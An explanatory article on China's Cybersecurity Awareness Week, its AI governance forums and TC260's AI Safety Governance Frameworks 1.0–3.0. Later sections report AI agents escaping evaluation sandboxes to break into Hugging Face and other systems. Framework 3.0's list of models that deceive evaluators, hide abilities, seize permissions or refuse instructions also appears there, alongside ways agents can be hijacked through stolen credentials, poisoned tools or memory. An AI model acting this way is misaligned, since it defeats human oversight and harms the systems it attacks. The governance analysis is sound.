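# China's National Cybersecurity Awareness Week and its AI security and governance forums

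## What is Cybersecurity Week, and who runs it?

China's National Cybersecurity Awareness Week (国家网络安全宣传周), or Cybersecurity Week, is an annual public campaign with a professional conference attached. For seven days, usually in September, government departments, schools, banks and telecoms companies across the country teach people about scams, passwords and personal data. Around the same days, one host city holds an opening ceremony, a summit forum, an exhibition and specialist meetings for officials, companies and researchers. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, has led the campaign since 2014. At each edition since 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has released a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of AI risks and measures against them. These releases are why writing on AI governance mentions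 the campaign.

In English, the event is called Publicity Week, Awareness Week or simply China Cybersecurity Week, because *xuanchuan* (宣传), the word translated as "awareness", also means publicity or propaganda.

### From Beijing to the provinces

The Communist Party's new leading group for cybersecurity, chaired by Xi Jinping, held its first meeting on 27 February 2014 and approved a work plan for the year that included a national week to involve the public in protecting networks. This account comes from 中央网信办's *网络安全知识笔记* (2015), a booklet of security tips that CAC produced, under its Party name, for the second Cybersecurity Week. The first ran from 24 to 30 November 2014. According to the booklet, eight organising bodies put on 25 kinds of activity, gave away more than 15 million handbooks and drew over 53,000 visitors to a hands-on exhibition. These are the organisers' own figures, and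 they measure effort rather than changes in people's security habits. The plans for 2015 did include what the booklet calls China's first survey of public cybersecurity awareness.

The stated purpose was to help people understand online risks and protect themselves, according to Xinhua's *Cyber security should avoid becoming Achilles' heel* (2014), published on the opening day. Liu Yunshan, the Politburo Standing Committee member who launched the event, also wanted to "improve people's ability to resist harmful information on the Internet" and to promote socialist core values, in Chinascope's translation. The 2015 booklet reflects both aims. Most of its pages cover antivirus software, phishing and the dangers of free Wi-Fi. Others contain advice not to believe or spread rumours, and a list of the usernames that Chinese rules forbid, such as those that harm the nation's honour or undermine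 state religious policy.

The first two editions centred on Beijing. In 2016 the organisers held the ceremony, the exhibition and the summit forum outside the capital for the first time, in Wuhan, according to 长江网's *国家网络安全宣传周 这些你知道吗?* (2016). Hosting is partly a reward for a city and partly a way to advertise it. A CAC official said in 浙江在线 (2016) that Wuhan deserved to host for its advanced use of information technology and its sound management. 济南日报's *一场国家级盛会的“济南之约”* (2026) made much the same case for Jinan, citing its 596 AI companies and a cybersecurity industry worth 19 billion yuan.

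Other parts of the country hold their own events even when they aren't hosting the national one. USITO's *Cybersecurity Week Held in Shanghai* (2017), from the US technology industry's office in Beijing, noted that provincial governments were launching their own weeks. Shanghai still holds one, and its tender for 2026, 上海政府采购网's *全市网络安全宣传周服务项目需求* (2026), calls for a contractor to plan a local opening ceremony for more than 300 guests, along with forums, a skills contest and a video competition.

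Trade exhibitions have been a prominent part of the week in its host cities for years. *Chengdu to host Cybersecurity Week in September* (Cao, 2018) described a planned exhibition of technology companies' security products, and Xinhua's *2019 China Cybersecurity Week expo opens in Tianjin* (2019) covered a similar one. More than 100 companies were due to exhibit through livestreams and 3D models for Zhengzhou's 2020 event (gov.cn, 2020). The number of specialist forums has grown more recently. China Daily's *Nationwide campaign to boost cybersecurity awareness* (2022) reported eight in Hefei. A year later, Xinhua's *China Cybersecurity Week focuses on cloud computing, automobile data security* (2023) reported 14 sub-forums and themed events for Fuzhou, and Jinan planned 15.

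The week has settled into September, apart from the October opening in Xi'an that Cao (2021) reported in *Cybersecurity Week kicks off*. Hong Kong's government sent delegations to the two host cities before Jinan and published accounts of both visits. ITIB's *SITI attends opening ceremony of 2024 China Cybersecurity Week* (2024) places the Guangzhou ceremony in the city's Nansha district, and the Hong Kong Government's *Hong Kong cybersecurity industry delegation attends 2025 China Cybersecurity Week* (2025) records the ceremony in Kunming.

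| Year | Host city | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Beijing | 24–30 November | 中央网信办 |
| 2015 | Beijing | 1–7 June | 中央网信办 |
| 2016 | Wuhan | 19–25 September | 长江网 |
| 2017 | Shanghai | 16–24 September | USITO |
| 2018 | Chengdu | 17–23 September | Cao |
| 2019 | Tianjin | Exhibition under way on 16 September | Xinhua |
| 2020 | Zhengzhou | 14–20 September | gov.cn |
| 2021 | Xi'an | Opened 11 October | Cao |
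| 2022 | Hefei | 5–11 September | China Daily |
| 2023 | Fuzhou | 11–17 September | Xinhua |
| 2024 | Guangzhou | Opened 8 September | ITIB |
| 2025 | Kunming | Opened 15 September | Hong Kong Government |
| 2026 | Jinan | 14–20 September | 济南日报 |

### The 2026 edition in Jinan

CAC presented the Jinan programme at a press conference on 1 September 2026, and the fullest account is by a China News Service reporter, 邵 (2026), in *2026年国家网络安全宣传周将举办，这些亮点值得期待*. Ten bodies organised the week jointly:

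- the Party's Central Propaganda Department
- CAC
- the Ministry of Education
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police
- the People's Bank of China, the central bank
- the National Radio and Television Administration
- the All-China Federation of Trade Unions
- the Communist Youth League
- the All-China Women's Federation

The organisers have changed since the early editions. The propaganda department, now listed first, was not an organiser in 2014 or 2015. The science ministry was an early organiser but has since dropped out, while the trade unions and the women's federation have joined. The newer members can reach many people, as a mass campaign needs to.

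The first half of the theme, "Cybersecurity for the people, cybersecurity by the people", was already in use as a slogan in 2017. The second half was new and translates roughly as "in the intelligent age, cybersecurity is the escort".

The general public mostly takes part in the week locally. After the opening came six theme days, which match the list of organisers fairly closely: campus day on 15 September, then days for telecoms, the rule of law, finance, young people and, on the 20th, personal information. Organisers also planned events in residential communities, villages, workplaces, government offices, schools and homes, plus an online quiz and a short-video competition. Much of this relies on ministries passing the work down. In an earlier example, the education ministry's department for ideological and political work, 教育部思想政治工作司 (2018), cited CAC's 2016 plan for the week when it asked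 universities to submit cybersecurity advertisements.

Officials, companies and researchers attended separate events, nearly all of them in one convention centre. The technology summit forum was held on the morning of 14 September. Its guests were department officials, representatives of the Hong Kong and Macao governments, academics and the heads of companies and internet platforms. The opening ceremony followed that afternoon. The 15 sub-forums, which included closed-door meetings and discussion sessions, took place over the next two days. Their subjects included critical infrastructure, open-source supply chains, cybersecurity insurance, car data, the wiping of old electronics, the use of AI to defend networks, and AI governance.

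The exhibition and the job fair served both audiences. The exhibition, from 13 to 17 September, had a trade side, where organisations announced what they needed and suppliers pitched new products. 王 (2026) reported for Xinhua, in *2026年国家网络安全宣传周将于9月14日至20日举办*, that it also had a public side with a "cybersecurity clinic" and AI-made digital doubles of people. The job fair introduced graduates to state-owned companies, internet and security firms and research institutes.

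Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework was released at the opening ceremony, the public-facing event of the week's professional half. Xinhua's *2026年国家网络安全宣传周开幕式在山东济南举行* (萧 and 王, 2026) lists it among the ceremony's releases, along with test results for AI in cybersecurity and a batch of home cameras registered for a security label. The state broadcaster's *2026年国家网络安全宣传周开幕* (央视新闻, 2026) also reports the release there. The Jinan newspaper's preview had expected the Framework at the summit forum, which took place in the same building on the same day as the ceremony.

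### CAC and TC260

CAC is one institution with two names. It is the Cyberspace Administration of China as a government agency and the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission as a Party body. The Commission is the leading group that created the week, renamed in 2018. Chinese reports on the week use the Party name, 中央网信办. CAC writes and enforces rules on online content, cybersecurity and personal data. It also issues licences, imposes fines and censors content. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the propaganda department. CAC's censorship role and its link to the propaganda department make it less surprising that a handbook on phishing includes a page on rumours.

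TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (网安标委), drafts China's national cybersecurity standards. It has no power to fine companies or approve AI models. It formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, the government's standards agency, but CAC directs its work. When TC260 and two partner organisations gathered more than 150 people in Guangzhou in 2024, the keynote speaker was Guo Tao, deputy head of CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau. The same bureau presented the Jinan programme two years later. The first priority Guo set out was to align with legislation, according to SESEC (2024), a European project that follows Chinese standards. SESEC calls this gathering, held on 11 September, the week's opening ceremony, but it was more likely TC260's own event, because Hong Kong's minister had already attended the opening ceremony on 8 September.

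A rough division of labour follows: CAC decides what needs regulating, and TC260 writes the technical text.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese title of the Framework contains the word *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety (freedom from accidental harm, as when a system malfunctions) and security (protection against attackers or threats to the state). Chinese speakers can add words to distinguish the two, but a translator faced with *anquan* alone has to choose. TC260 itself translates the word inconsistently. It uses "AI safety" for the Framework but "basic security requirements" for its standard for generative AI services, which has the same word in its Chinese title.

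Official writing uses *anquan* in different senses without marking the shift. *智启新潮护安澜* (2026), a commentary published by CAC's own outlet 中国网信 during the Jinan week, uses the word for national security, for the defence of networks and for technology that stays "secure and controllable". Its opening example is a July 2026 incident in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools on their own, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then acknowledged that the agents were its own and had run out of control. The commentary calls the incident an *anquan* challenge, which covers both the security breach at Hugging Face and the safety failure at OpenAI.

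The word also has a political meaning that "AI safety" lacks in English. The same commentary repeats Xi's remark that cybersecurity affects political, economic, cultural, social and military security. English readers should therefore expect "AI safety" in a Chinese title to cover more than accidents and runaway systems, and should not assume that "AI security" refers only to hacking.

### Which documents bind

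Chinese authorities publish several kinds of text on AI, and only some of them can get a company into trouble.

Laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee bind everyone in the country. The central one here is the Cybersecurity Law, 全国人大常委会's *中华人民共和国网络安全法* (2016). Under Article 6 of the original text, the state takes measures to raise cybersecurity awareness across society, which the week had already been doing for two years. The Standing Committee amended the law on 28 October 2025 and added a passage on AI. As 中国网信 quotes it, the state supports basic AI research, improves ethical norms and strengthens risk monitoring and *anquan* supervision. The passage gives the government a general direction and leaves the detail to lower-ranking texts.

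Departmental rules (部门规章), which ministries and agencies issue within the limits of the law, supply much of that detail and are also binding. One example is CAC's 2023 measures on generative AI (AI that produces text or images on request).

The prefix of a national standard shows whether it is binding. Companies must follow standards marked GB, such as GB 45438-2025 on labels for AI-generated content. Standards marked GB/T, such as TC260's security requirements for generative AI services, are recommended, and are voluntary unless a rule or contract requires them. GB/Z marks guidance, which is not binding. In July 2026 officials released seven GB/Z documents on how AI agents from different makers should identify, find and work with one another, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's trade weekly, *网信产业动态周报* (2026).

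TC260 also publishes texts in its own name, mainly practice guides (实践指南), which explain how to handle a particular problem. The committee can issue these faster than a national standard, and they are not binding. Its guidelines on ethics and *anquan* in AI applications, which the May issue of *网信产业动态周报* (2026) reported, are similar but have a different label.

A framework is the least binding of all. It sorts risks into types and recommends what developers, users and regulators might do about them. All three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework are documents of this kind. Ignoring a framework is not in itself illegal, but a law, a rule or a GB standard may already require some of what it recommends.

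## How did AI become a main subject of the forums?

As late as 2023, Xinhua's headline about Cybersecurity Week in Fuzhou mentioned cloud computing and car data but not AI. The headline is weak evidence of what the 14 sub-forums and events covered, and some of them may well have touched on AI.

From 2024, the Framework gave AI a regular place among the week's announcements. 光明日报's *筑牢智能时代的网络安全防线* (2026), written from Jinan, mentions the 2024 and 2025 editions only in connection with Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0. It does not include the number of sub-forums that dealt with AI in those years or the names of their speakers.

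By September 2026, AI appeared throughout the programme, including in the official theme, which referred to the "intelligent age". The Cybersecurity Law had since gained its passage on AI, and 李 and 谢 (2026) reported for 中国新闻网 that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun cited this change when a reporter asked about the Jinan week. Companies and individuals had also begun to use AI agents, and officials had begun to worry about them.

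### Five risks, according to CAC

CAC set out those worries at its press conference on 1 September 2026. Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the cybersecurity coordination bureau, told the state broadcaster that AI posed five kinds of *anquan* risk. 央视新闻's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports her remarks at length.

Wang Lihong began with technical fragility, meaning flaws in the technology that are hard to remove. Deep-learning systems reach their answers through calculations that people can't easily follow, so engineers struggle to trace a fault to its cause. A tiny change to an input can produce a wrong answer. Training data may contain deliberate or accidental biases, which a model then learns and repeats. In her view, these weaknesses seriously limit the use of AI in areas with high safety requirements and little room for error.

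The second risk, sudden jumps in what models can do, covers two dangers. One is that some advanced models have become much better at finding software vulnerabilities, so attackers need less skill and defenders can no longer rely on fixed rules and on patching known flaws. The other is "extreme" loss of control, which Wang Lihong said called for a high degree of vigilance. She referred to recent incidents at several large technology companies in which agents undergoing safety evaluations escaped their sandboxes (closed test environments) and attacked real systems.

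Wang Lihong named no company, but the description fits the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. *全球AI安全实战化大考 中国开源方案打入前三* (千龙网, 2026) recounts how OpenAI agents under evaluation found vulnerabilities and planned their own route in. *AI大模型重构安全攻防* (胡, 2026) mentions the break-in alongside tests in which Anthropic's Claude models entered three organisations' systems without authorisation. The two cases together may be why she spoke of several companies.

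Fast-changing applications came third. Agents have taken AI from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so a system's actions can now cause harm as well as its text. Wang Lihong's example was OpenClaw, an agent that became hugely popular in early 2026. It has system-level privileges on a user's computer, so it can run commands directly and call up files and tools across networks. Many of the "skills" that users add to such agents have also proved unsafe. An attacker who takes over such an agent could use it to get further into a network, launch attacks on others or steal secrets.

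Her fourth risk was misuse, in which she included illegal and misleading content, easier entry into ethically sensitive fields such as biology and genetics, and falling demand for traditional labour. The last fits oddly under misuse, because a company that replaces staff with AI is usually using the product as its maker intended.

The final risk Wang Lihong described was "technological hegemony". She accused certain countries of using export controls to create supply chain barriers, publishing false test reports to discredit other countries' models, and exploiting their advantage in training data to spread their own values. She didn't name the United States, but the complaint about export controls makes it the obvious target.

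The remarks list the five without ranking them. An official warning about runaway AI is significant, particularly from the bureau that handles cybersecurity, but this one appeared alongside job losses and a trade dispute.

### The main forum: attack, defence and supply chains

More than 1,100 people attended the technology summit forum on 14 September, according to 中国网's *2026年国家网络安全宣传周网络安全技术高峰论坛在济南举行* (2026). They included the president of the Information Engineering University, which belongs to the military's Cyberspace Force.

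In the opening address, Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of CAC, described AI mainly as a means of attack and defence. Wang argued that AI-driven attacks are becoming smarter, more automated and harder to notice, and are now a "key variable" in national cybersecurity. In response, Wang proposed a national defence system with AI at its core, in which detecting a threat at one point leads to protection across the whole network. Wang also called for better protection of AI itself, more trained specialists, and a system to monitor AI, warn of risks, respond to emergencies and test for safety.

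The keynote speakers approached the subject from their own fields. Ji Mingbin, general manager of China Southern Power Grid, represented the operators of critical infrastructure, and the forum's topics included using AI to protect that infrastructure. Wang Xiaoyun of Tsinghua University argued that cryptography can provide reliable support for AI security. Cryptography might, for example, help determine whether a picture is real. 中国网's *AI向前，安全必须先行* (2026) describes a Shandong University team that is trying to verify images with zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

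The most developed argument in the published accounts is from Yun Xiaochun, chief scientist at Zhongguancun Laboratory, on what he called the AI supply chain. An AI system depends on seven kinds of asset: data, models, software, computing power, platforms, tools and services. If a supplier changes any of them, the finished system may behave differently, even though its owner has changed nothing. Yun therefore rejected building a system once and approving it once. He wanted developers to start verifying components while building with open-source material, and to keep looking for problems while the system runs. According to *人工智能重塑网络安全治理格局* (禹 and 赖, 2026), he also wanted operators to be ready to replace a component or stop using it.

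Agents pose a serious problem for any regulator that tests a model only before launch, because an agent that passes in March may have a new underlying model and a dozen new tools by June.

Company speakers were more interested in the speed of attacks and the permissions given to AI agents. Yang Xiaoning, Huawei's global cybersecurity officer, said the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its first exploitation was 1.1 days, and wanted companies to manage agents' identities and permissions as they would those of employees. Wei Dongxiao, who runs the security company 中孚信息, warned that attackers can use large models to make data theft look like ordinary business activity. Software that detects only unusual behaviour would miss such theft.

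These points may all be sound, but the people making them have security products to sell, which gives them a commercial reason to talk about AI. 胡 cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that Chinese revenue from AI security will grow from 4.41 billion yuan in 2025 to 34.03 billion in 2030, or about 50% a year. IDC expects the cybersecurity market as a whole to grow by about 9% a year.

Loss of control was prominent on 1 September but doesn't appear in either of the 中国网 articles on the main forum or in the 光明日报 overview. Speakers may still have raised it, but the reporters wrote mostly about people attacking systems, with or without AI.

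### The AI safety governance forum

AI had a sub-forum to itself on 15 September. 云冈融媒体's *【2026年国家网络安全宣传周】2026年国家网络安全宣传周人工智能安全治理论坛在济南举办* (2026) puts the attendance at more than 300, from government departments, research institutes and internet companies. Three bodies hosted it:

- the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies (中国网络空间研究院)
- CNCERT/CC, the national centre that coordinates the response to cyber emergencies
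- the Cybersecurity Association of China

Two CAC bureaus, Wang Lihong's and one responsible for enforcement, were the official contacts. CAC's magazine 中国网信 and the news site 光明网 organised the forum with Baidu, which develops AI models that CAC regulates.

Wang Jingtao spoke here too, this time about regulation, and recommended "inclusive and prudent" oversight that can adapt quickly, more work on making AI secure from within, and shared responsibility among the parties involved. The first recommendation contains a familiar tension, because officials want to leave companies room to innovate while they keep adding rules. Zhao Zeliang, who heads the Cybersecurity Association, and the Beihang University professor Zheng Zhiming gave the keynote speeches. Other participants discussed how to contain the risks of AI agents, how to govern AI from development to use, and how schools and banks were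 applying it.

One sub-forum covered defending networks with AI. AI also came up at a sub-forum on public awareness, where Zhang Long of the security company 奇安信 argued that security education should start in adolescence and described his company's AI security contest for young people.

Agents were the main attraction in the exhibition hall. 中国网's *2026网安周丨AI安全成果集中亮相 智能体元素突出* (2026) reports more than 40 exhibitors, including China Mobile, which showed a platform for supervising agents, and Tencent, which showed a security centre for its own agent product. Ant Group showed a network of "trusted agents". 禹 and 赖 report that Ant Group has also published a protocol for interactions between agents. Under the protocol, agents confirm each other's identity, communicate over an encrypted channel, protect the user's instructions and keep each step within set limits.

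### What was new in Jinan

Apart from Framework 3.0, the most prominently scheduled AI release was the *2026年人工智能技术赋能网络安全应用测试结果* (results of the 2026 tests of AI applied to cybersecurity), which organisers released at the opening ceremony. 萧 and 王 give only the title and do not describe the tasks, testers or scores. The title makes clear that the tests concerned AI as a tool for security work.

The organisers of the AI safety governance forum released results from a 2026 "crowd test" of the safety of large models. In a crowd test, many outside testers look for flaws. 云冈融媒体 mentions the results but doesn't say which models were tested or what the testers found. A "basic corpus", a collection of language data for AI, was also released at the forum, with equally little public detail.

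A test of AI firewalls resembles these but is not one of them. A laboratory of the China Electronics Standardization Institute ran the test and announced the first results in Jinan at the final of a cybersecurity competition, a side event of the week. 东方网's *中国电子技术标准化研究院赛西实验室首批人工智能防火墙测评* (2026) reports that a Huawei firewall met the standard T/CCIA 006-2026, which covers the product's security functions, its own security, central management and assurance. The article reads like an advertisement. It gives no scores and mentions no product that failed, and the standard carries the initials of the industry alliance that co-hosted the competition.

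TC260's practice guides on the secure use of AI (人工智能应用安全指引) also came out at the governance forum. TC260 had released a draft of the general volume, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), for comment in January. Drafts for healthcare and education followed in June, with comments due by the 24th, according to LexisNexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026). The healthcare draft kept doctors as the decision-makers in medical practice. 云冈融媒体 doesn't list the volumes released in September, so it is unclear whether these two were among them.

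The January draft also lists the organisations that wrote it, including two large state banks, data centres belonging to the health and education ministries, CNCERT/CC, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Ant Group. Several of these companies were in Jinan in September to speak or exhibit. They had been part of the process that led to the release for at least eight months.

TC260 also uses the week for subjects other than AI. At a sub-forum on wiping old electronics, it released three more practice guides, according to the People's Daily report *三项网络安全标准实践指南发布* (金, 2026). The guides explain how to erase storage chips, how recyclers should record and label the wiping of devices, and how to clear phones and tablets. More than 30 chip makers, electronics manufacturers, recyclers and other organisations helped to write them.

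Some documents mentioned in reports on the week were issued elsewhere. 禹 and 赖 discuss official opinions on agents that CAC and two other government bodies had issued in May. The opinions call for security rules covering agents from development to maintenance, and for a way to share warnings about their supply chains. The World Internet Conference (2026) reported that TC260 released its guidelines on AI ethics at a conference in Nanning, also in May.

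### AI for everyone else

The public campaign covers more ordinary topics. A typical example is an explainer by 光明网, featured among the commentaries on 中国网's topic page *2026年国家网络安全宣传周* (2026). In the headline, 光明网 urges readers to understand how AI makes decisions and not to let recommendation algorithms lead them. This choice of subject makes sense because most people encounter AI in a video or shopping app long before they install an agent that can control their computer.

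Children receive particular attention. At the summit forum, Communist Youth League officials presented a national survey of how minors use the internet. According to 光明日报, 78.5% of the young internet users surveyed had used AI tools for study, creative work or entertainment, and 83% of the teachers worried about students misusing AI. The newspaper adds that many minors can't recognise AI-generated content or spot a biased algorithm.

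## What do the three AI Safety Governance Frameworks say?

All three Frameworks have much the same parts: principles, a classification of risks, technical measures, governance measures and practical guidelines.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) includes in its risk classification the danger that AI could help non-experts design nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. To address this risk, its technical measures say developers should keep sensitive data on such weapons out of their training sets and get better at tracing what people use their systems for. Its governance measures include special requirements for certain users and uses. Its guidelines advise companies that offer AI services to reserve the right, in their contracts, to cut off customers who misuse the services.

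The organisations in charge of the drafting have changed from version to version:

| Version | Released | Drafting bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | TC260, with input from the AI community |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | CNCERT/CC, with AI institutions, research institutes and companies; published as a TC260 document |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | TC260, with the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, research institutes and companies |

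In its statement on 2.0, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, CAC credits CNCERT/CC, the national cyber emergency centre, with organising the work. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that the acknowledgements include companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. TC260 organised the work on 3.0 under CAC's guidance, according to the official notice in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The notice names only two partners, so CNCERT/CC may still have contributed.

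### Framework 1.0: two classes of risk

TC260 initially listed 26 risks, half of them inherent to AI and half arising from its applications. The inherent risks came from models and algorithms, data, and the systems that run them. They included reasoning that nobody can follow, biased training data and hidden backdoors. TC260 grouped the application risks into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. The cognitive category covered personalised feeds that narrow what people see and the use of AI-made propaganda to interfere in other countries.

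Version 1.0 had separate guidelines for developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public. A government department or power company, for example, should be able to switch quickly to human methods after an accident. Ordinary users should read the terms of service and avoid entering sensitive information unnecessarily.

Much of this is sensible but hard to check. TC260 recommended registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold", but did not define the threshold. It told developers to run regular safety tests, both manual and automated, but did not specify which tests to use or what result counts as a pass.

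### Framework 2.0: a third class and five grades

Commentators usually credit 2.0 with adding AI's wider effects on society. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a television interview that 1.0 focused on inherent and application risks, while 2.0 expanded to derivative risks, such as challenges to employment and ethics. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) excerpts the interview.

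The third class was new, but much of its content was already in 1.0. Under "ethical risks", 1.0 covered discrimination, a growing "intelligence divide" between regions, upheaval in views on employment, fertility and education, and AI that escapes human control. The passage on employment and education reappears in 2.0 almost unchanged, judging by the quotations in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025). Geopolitechs describes 1.0 as having a derivative class that covered, among other things, the electricity use of data centres, but the 1.0 text has no such class and doesn't mention their electricity use.

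TC260 added some social risks in 2.0. While 1.0 had referred vaguely to changing views on employment, 2.0 argued that as capital, technology and data become more important to production, labour loses value and demand for traditional workers falls sharply. TC260 also warned that the disorderly construction of computing centres was using up electricity, land and water. It added the risk that people might become emotionally dependent on human-like AI. The closest 1.0 had come to this was asking users to protect minors from addiction.

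In 1.0, TC260 recommended sharing AI technology on open-source terms, partly to make China's supply chain more secure. By 2025, Chinese developers had released many powerful models that anyone could download, and TC260 also treated open-source AI as a risk. It warned that flaws in these models could spread to every product built on them, and that criminals could use them to train malicious models. It proposed strengthening the assessment of how flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer call this countermeasure unsatisfying, and it does not address criminal use.

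The weapons passage has a similar gap. TC260 said in 2.0 that terrorists might get dangerous knowledge through retrieval, in which a system looks up documents while it answers. But one of the countermeasures, excluding sensitive data from training, comes almost word for word from 1.0 and cannot stop a system from finding a document after training.

The main practical addition was a method for grading risk. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists three factors (the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use) and five grades (low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious).

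A hypothetical AI system that works out drug doses in a hospital shows how the grading works. The scenario raises the grade because a mistake could injure a patient. The level of intelligence matters too, because a system that plans a treatment and changes doses by itself is riskier than one that does a simple calculation for a doctor to approve. Scale also matters, since an error that might harm a handful of people on one ward might harm thousands if it happened in every hospital in a province. A simple tool on one ward could plausibly rate as "moderate", while the independent system used across the province could be "major" or worse.

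Two careful assessors could still disagree about those grades. TC260 left each sector's regulators to adapt the method, so health officials would have to decide the boundaries between grades in this case. Sheehan and Singer describe the scheme as "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". Ten days after publishing it, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading.

TC260 also rearranged the guidelines in 2.0, replacing the lists for each kind of organisation or user with one for each stage in the life of an AI system: research and development, deployment, operation and use. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures, including checking outside tools for vulnerabilities before deployment and logging during operation. Some of the detail was already in 1.0, including Geopolitechs' example for the development stage, the ability to go back to an earlier version of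 a model.

### Framework 3.0: AI that acts

A change in AI products lies behind the third version. In the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee describes the rise of agents and the spread of AI from specialist settings to everyday products, such as personal assistants and phones with built-in agents. Five principles follow:

- **Be inclusive and prudent.** Regulators should give new technology room to make and correct mistakes, but act promptly on risks to people's rights, the public interest, national security or human survival.
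- **Follow the risk, and stay agile.** They should grade risks, match measures to the grade and keep adjusting as the technology develops.
- **Combine technology with management.** Developers, service providers and users each have their own responsibilities, with government, industry and the public keeping watch.
- **Cooperate openly.** Countries should work towards a global governance framework through bodies such as the World AI Cooperation Organization.
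- **Ensure trustworthy use and prevent loss of control.** Laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency response should keep AI under human control at all times.

The first four principles date from 1.0 and the fifth from 2.0. In the introduction to them, TC260 makes the innovative development of AI the top priority, as it did in 2024. It also calls for work on shared rules for catastrophic AI risks, which the 1.0 principles didn't mention.

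The list of inherent risks has grown from 13 to 17. One addition is unreliable safety mechanisms. TC260 says that the maker of a closed model designs its safety rules alone, and outsiders can hardly audit them. It adds that users of an open-source model may remove or weaken its safety mechanisms, and no one can repair every copy. Another new risk is synthetic data, which is training material generated by AI. Poor synthetic data can compound a model's errors and make it lose rare information.

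Agents now have their own section among the application risks, with four entries. Imagine that a company gives an agent access to its email and its payment system:

- **Identity and permissions.** A thief steals the agent's login credentials, or the company has given it more authority than the job requires.
- **Reasoning and planning.** The agent misunderstands an instruction to "clear" old invoices and pays them all, or an attacker redirects it towards a different goal.
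- **Tool use.** A plug-in that should look up a supplier's bank details returns a criminal's account number.
- **Memory.** The agent stores the false number and uses it again the next month, or an attacker steals what it remembers.

TC260 lists the four types of risk without these examples, but the examples show why it separated them. Better passwords would help with the first but not the second.

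Embodied AI, such as robots and self-driving vehicles, also has its own section. Jammed sensors, false signals or a sudden change in light may cause a machine to detect its surroundings incorrectly. That mistake, a model's hallucination (false output presented as fact) or a hardware fault may lead the machine to injure someone. TC260 also covers close contact between people and machines. A care robot, for example, might cross someone's physical boundaries or encourage emotional dependence, and it may be unclear who is responsible for the harm. In groups of machines, such as warehouse robots, one machine's failure may spread to the others.

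In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng called the separate treatment of agents and embodied AI a "structural" change in governance. Wen argued that the internet used to reflect events in the physical world, whereas an agent's actions online can now cause them. This argument fits robots better than it fits the agent section, where the harms are mostly digital, such as unauthorised access and leaked data. Version 1.0 had also already covered physical harm from faulty self-driving and medical AI.

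The third new section covers AI's effect on cybersecurity, which 1.0 treated in a single entry about people who use AI to find vulnerabilities, crack passwords or write phishing emails. The new section has three parts. The first two, on less skilled attackers and outdated defences, match Wang Lihong's warnings at the press conference, though TC260 adds that countries or organisations with weaker AI may fall behind. In the third, TC260 says that an agent may start an attack nobody ordered, because breaking into a system helps it finish a legitimate task.

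A box in this section explains how the last of these can happen. Developers give agents permission to use networks, run programs and change files. If the limits on an agent's behaviour, the isolation of its test environment and the live monitoring are all inadequate, the agent can turn strange reasoning directly into real actions. TC260 adds that advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks on their own and broken out of test environments.

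In 1.0, TC260 used the word "sandbox" for a test environment. In 3.0 it also discusses regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try new products under supervision, with more tolerance for mistakes. The first principle of 3.0 endorses them, and the governance measures include a section on building "flexible, dynamic, and controllable" ones. This approach fits TC260's aim of putting innovation first while maintaining safety throughout, but it relies on mistakes being small enough to correct.

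Agents also take up most of the appendices. The appendix with the framework for managing agent risk fills nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese version, nearly twice as many as the other two together. Those two cover how to grade risks, which still uses the three factors from 2.0, and the basic principles of trustworthy AI.

### Loss of control, from 2024 to 2026

Framework 1.0 listed loss of control last among its risks. TC260 classed it as a future ethical risk, warning that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try "to seize control from humans". The framework proposed little to address this. Of its two technical measures for ethical risks, one concerned discrimination and the other called for emergency controls on AI in key sectors such as government and infrastructure. The guidelines added that users in those sectors should keep AI under human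 authorisation and control.

TC260 kept most of the wording in 2.0, as Jiang's quotations show, but added a sudden and unexpected "leap" in intelligence as a possible cause. It also moved the risk to the new derivative class. More importantly, it improved the remedies. The new fifth principle was about preventing loss of control, and in an appendix on trustworthy AI, TC260 called for human control at critical stages so that people would keep the final decision. For extreme situations, it suggested circuit breakers, which halt a system when something goes wrong, and "one-click control". Both are useful only if the system doesn't interfere with them.

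By 2026, TC260 had reports of models doing that. Version 3.0 still lists escape from human control as a derivative risk, but it also lists related behaviour as an inherent risk of models, under the heading "behaviour departs from expectations". To complete a task, a model may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. Acquiring outside resources was part of the distant scenario in 1.0, but 3.0 lists it alongside hallucinations as a fault that developers should expect in their own products.

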